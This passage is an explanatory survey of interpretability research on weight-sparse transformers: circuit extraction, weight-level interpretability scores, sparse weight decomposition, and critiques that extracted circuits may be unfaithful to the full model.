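To measure how readable a model is, they wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. A node in the circuit is a neuron, an attention channel, or a single place where a layer reads from or writes to one dimension of the residual stream. An optimiser removes as many nodes as possible while keeping the loss at 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the correct answer. Removed nodes are fixed at their average activation over the training text.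 The size of the circuit is the number of nonzero weights between the remaining nodes.

When a sparse model and a dense model had the same general loss on Python code, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Part of this difference comes from measuring circuit size by counting weights, because the same number of nodes has fewer connections between them in a sparse model. A replication that counted nodes instead still found smaller circuits in the sparse models on two of its three tasks.

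### Closing a string

The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to follow weight by weight. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections. The first MLP layer contains two neurons that respond to an opening quotation mark. With made-up activations, they behave like this:

| | Double quote | Single quote | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote detector | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Quote type | +1 | −1 | 0 |

A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the quote type as its value. Its query at the prediction position is roughly constant and positive, so the head attends to the token where the detector is active. If it puts 0.9 of its attention there, it adds +0.9 to the residual stream for a double quote and −0.9 for a single quote. Adding a positive number favours a closing double quote, and adding a negative number favours a closing single quote.

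Gao and colleagues checked that the query is constant by holding it fixed throughout the training data. This raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the head's contribution. The neurons and attention channels in this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, of which the circuit uses 9, so they think someone could find the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

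Researchers used a circuit for nested lists to predict errors in the complete model. To decide between one closing bracket and two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all earlier tokens. Two brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but two among 40 give 0.05, the same as one among 20. The researchers therefore expected the model to mistake a long nested list for a flat one, which it did. Unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list made the model mistake that list for a nested one. Similarly capable dense models also failed on long lists. This is better evidence than a small circuit alone, because the researchers tested the explanation on new inputs without removing anything from the model.

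This circuit would be much harder to find from the weights alone. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the parts left out of the simplified explanation have another 1,217.

### Fewer paths, but still paths

Sparsity reduces the number of paths. In a chain of dense layers with 2,048 units each, about 8.6 billion (2,048³) three-hop paths lead into each unit. If each unit has only four incoming connections, that number falls to 64 (4³). A person can check 64 paths one by one, and the effects of many weak connections are less likely to add up unnoticed.

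But researchers still have to follow the paths that remain. In the quotation-mark circuit, which closing mark the weight from the quote-type neuron to the head favours also depends on the signs of the weights before and after it. The detector only directs attention to the right token and adds nothing to the answer, so the circuit can't be described as a single sum of path strengths.

Another circuit uses two heads to track whether the variable `current` holds a set or a string. The first head copies the variable's name to the token that gives its type. When the name appears again, the second head uses the name to find that token and copies the type to the current position. This resembles the induction head in the two-layer model, where the later head's role could be seen only by reading its weights together with the earlier head's.

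Even a very sparse network can have a misleading direct weight, like the one from A to B in the three-unit network, which has only three connections.

### What sparsity costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run, partly because graphics processors multiply solid blocks of numbers much faster than scattered ones. Gao and colleagues think that better software could help, but that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

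If a model's total size is fixed, reducing its number of nonzero weights makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions. But the researchers struggled to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists this as a problem. In harder tasks, concepts also remained spread over several nodes that had other uses.

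To interpret an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it, with linear maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quote type and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. The result suggests that the two models represent the quote type in corresponding ways, but not that they use the same connections.

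A less expensive option is to rewrite the weights of a finished model. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate a dense weight matrix W by the product of two sparse ones:

W_pq ≈ Σ_i A_pi·B_iq

Each new unit i reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so the direct weight from input p to output q becomes a sum of two-hop paths through these units. A unit with three inputs and three outputs can replace nine entries of W with six numbers. The best choice of nodes can therefore shorten the whole description even though it makes paths longer.

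Yan and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5-27B. Their circuits generally needed fewer connections than those from transcoders to preserve the model's answers equally well, and fitting the matrices took less than 1% as much data. But most tests replaced only one matrix, so the rest of each model stayed dense and the circuits don't cover the paths through it. In GPT-2 small, they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices, but the errors accumulated, so they had to train the nonzero values further.

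### Testing weights one at a time

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in another. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a single weight has a describable role across all text. They tested MLP weights from four models: a sparse code model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse model and a dense model that Drori (2026) trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a standard dense language model.

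For each weight, the researchers compared the model's predictions with and without it. They then gave a language model the passages where removing the weight changed the predictions most, and it wrote up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters. For one weight in the code model, the best rule was that it matters when the current token is "import" or "from".

To score a rule, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the rule holds:

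recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L_normal) / (L_removed − L_normal)

Here L_normal is the loss of the complete model, L_removed is the loss without the weight, and L_rule is the loss with the weight present only where the rule holds. They also computed the same quantity with the weight present only where the rule does not hold, and called it the inverse. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Keeping the weight only where the rule holds reduces the increase to 0.0001, so recovery is 0.9. Keeping it only where the rule does not hold reduces the increase to 0.0008, so the inverse is 0.2.

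A weight passes if recovery is at least 0.75 and the inverse is at most 0.25. The rule must also hold at no more than half of all positions, since a rule that always holds would explain nothing. The strictest test repeats the scoring on ten new sets of text and requires a reliably high average.

| Share of nonzero weights that pass | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten sets of new text |
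|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

(The abstract gives 12% to 31% for the sparse models, which matches none of these columns. An earlier version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17% to 35%, as in the middle column.)

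The two story models have the same architecture, so the difference between 9.6% and 1.5% is good evidence that sparsity gives individual weights more specific roles. Weights in dense models usually have smaller effects, which are harder to measure, but the sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size. The absolute rates are less certain because they changed by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

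Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that weights of zero are trivially interpretable, so most parameters in a sparse model have an explanation. But training set those weights to zero, and the difficult question is how to interpret the rest. Some weights may fail only because the rules can refer to nearby tokens but not to the meaning of a passage.

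One weight in the code model reduces the chance of a closing quotation mark while a string is still open. The best rule based on the current token alone scored −0.98, because the same token can open or close a string. A rule that could also use the previous eight tokens scored 0.83. So a fixed weight can have a clear role that depends on context.

Single weights can also reveal more than the activation of the unit they feed, which shows only the sum of its inputs. One neuron in the code model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights, whose rules distinguish one-, two- and three-digit numbers. In the sparse story model, a neuron that responds to verbs of speech has positive weights that matter on words such as "said" and "whispered", and negative weights that matter on "thought" and "believed".

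The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes, as the researchers acknowledge. Removing a weight also measures its effect through everything that comes after it. So a successful rule is evidence that the weight has a consistent role, but it doesn't replace tracing the paths from that weight to the output.

### Small circuits that differ from the model

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori argues that the small circuits extracted from sparse models can work differently from the models. Drori trained two-layer models, one dense and three with between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 weights nonzero, and used a method similar to Gao and colleagues' to find circuits for three tasks. One task was to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and a similar sentence about Mia with "she". In this replication, the sparse models had smaller circuits than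 the dense one on two tasks, but only two of the three sparse models did on the third.

Drori then changed the pronoun task so that the correct continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The original model had no reason to learn this, so it shouldn't contain a circuit for it. The method still found a circuit with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The nonsense task was harder than the ordinary one, which needed about 10 nodes.

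A commenter on the post explains that this can happen because many important nodes in a large network offset one another, so one can get almost any result by choosing which nodes to remove. Suppose node P raises the score of "is" by 4 after male names and node Q lowers it by 4. In the complete model, the two effects cancel. If the search keeps P and removes Q, the circuit predicts "is". Both weights are real and easy to read, but the circuit omits the path through Q that cancels P's effect.

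Circuits for the ordinary tasks can also misrepresent the original model. In the original model, one head attends strongly to the name before choosing the pronoun. In the circuit, it attends equally to all tokens and gets the right answer only because the remaining value channels hardly respond to anything but names. Some nodes also change roles. For example, one responds to male names in the original model, but in the circuit it responds to female names with the opposite sign.

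The clearest test used sentences such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged", which should continue with "her". During the search for a circuit, the two names always had different genders. Two rules fit those sentences: use the pronoun for the first name, or use the opposite of the second name's gender. The rules give different pronouns when both names have the same gender. The model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% on such sentences, so it can't have been following the second rule. Drori repeated the search 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched.

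Layer normalization accounts for some of this. When most nodes are removed, it amplifies the outputs of the few that remain, as it does when researchers ablate an attention head. Fixing the scaling factors at their original values led to much larger circuits. These circuits handled sentences with matching genders better in the model with a width of 3,072 but worse in the model with a width of 1,024.

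As the post states, Drori's results count against the search for circuits, not against sparse training. They may not fully apply to the circuits of Gao and colleagues, who replaced removed nodes with their average activations. Drori set them to zero because this gave smaller circuits. This choice surprised a commenter, who had generally found that averages gave smaller circuits. Drori concedes that averages might have been more faithful, but with them even the pronoun task needed around 100 nodes.

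Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that their circuits don't meet the strictest standard, which requires being able to replace a removed node's activation with any value it takes on ordinary text. They did show that removing a circuit's nodes from the full model badly damages its performance on the task. So the model needs those nodes, but they may not do the same thing in the circuit as in the model. The successful prediction about long lists is a better answer to Drori's criticism, though it covers only one circuit.

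The commenter who described the offsetting nodes suggests a stricter search, in which an opponent tries to make the loss as high as possible by choosing which discarded nodes to switch off. In the example with P and Q, the opponent could make the circuit for "is" fail by leaving Q on.

More than one circuit may preserve the right behaviour. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained dense and sparse versions of a transformer to predict steps in simple logical proofs. They compared circuits from the dense version with circuits from a version in which 75% of the weights were zero. The circuits' connections overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance. The ten most important attention heads seemed to overlap much more, but many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when they broke the ties at random.
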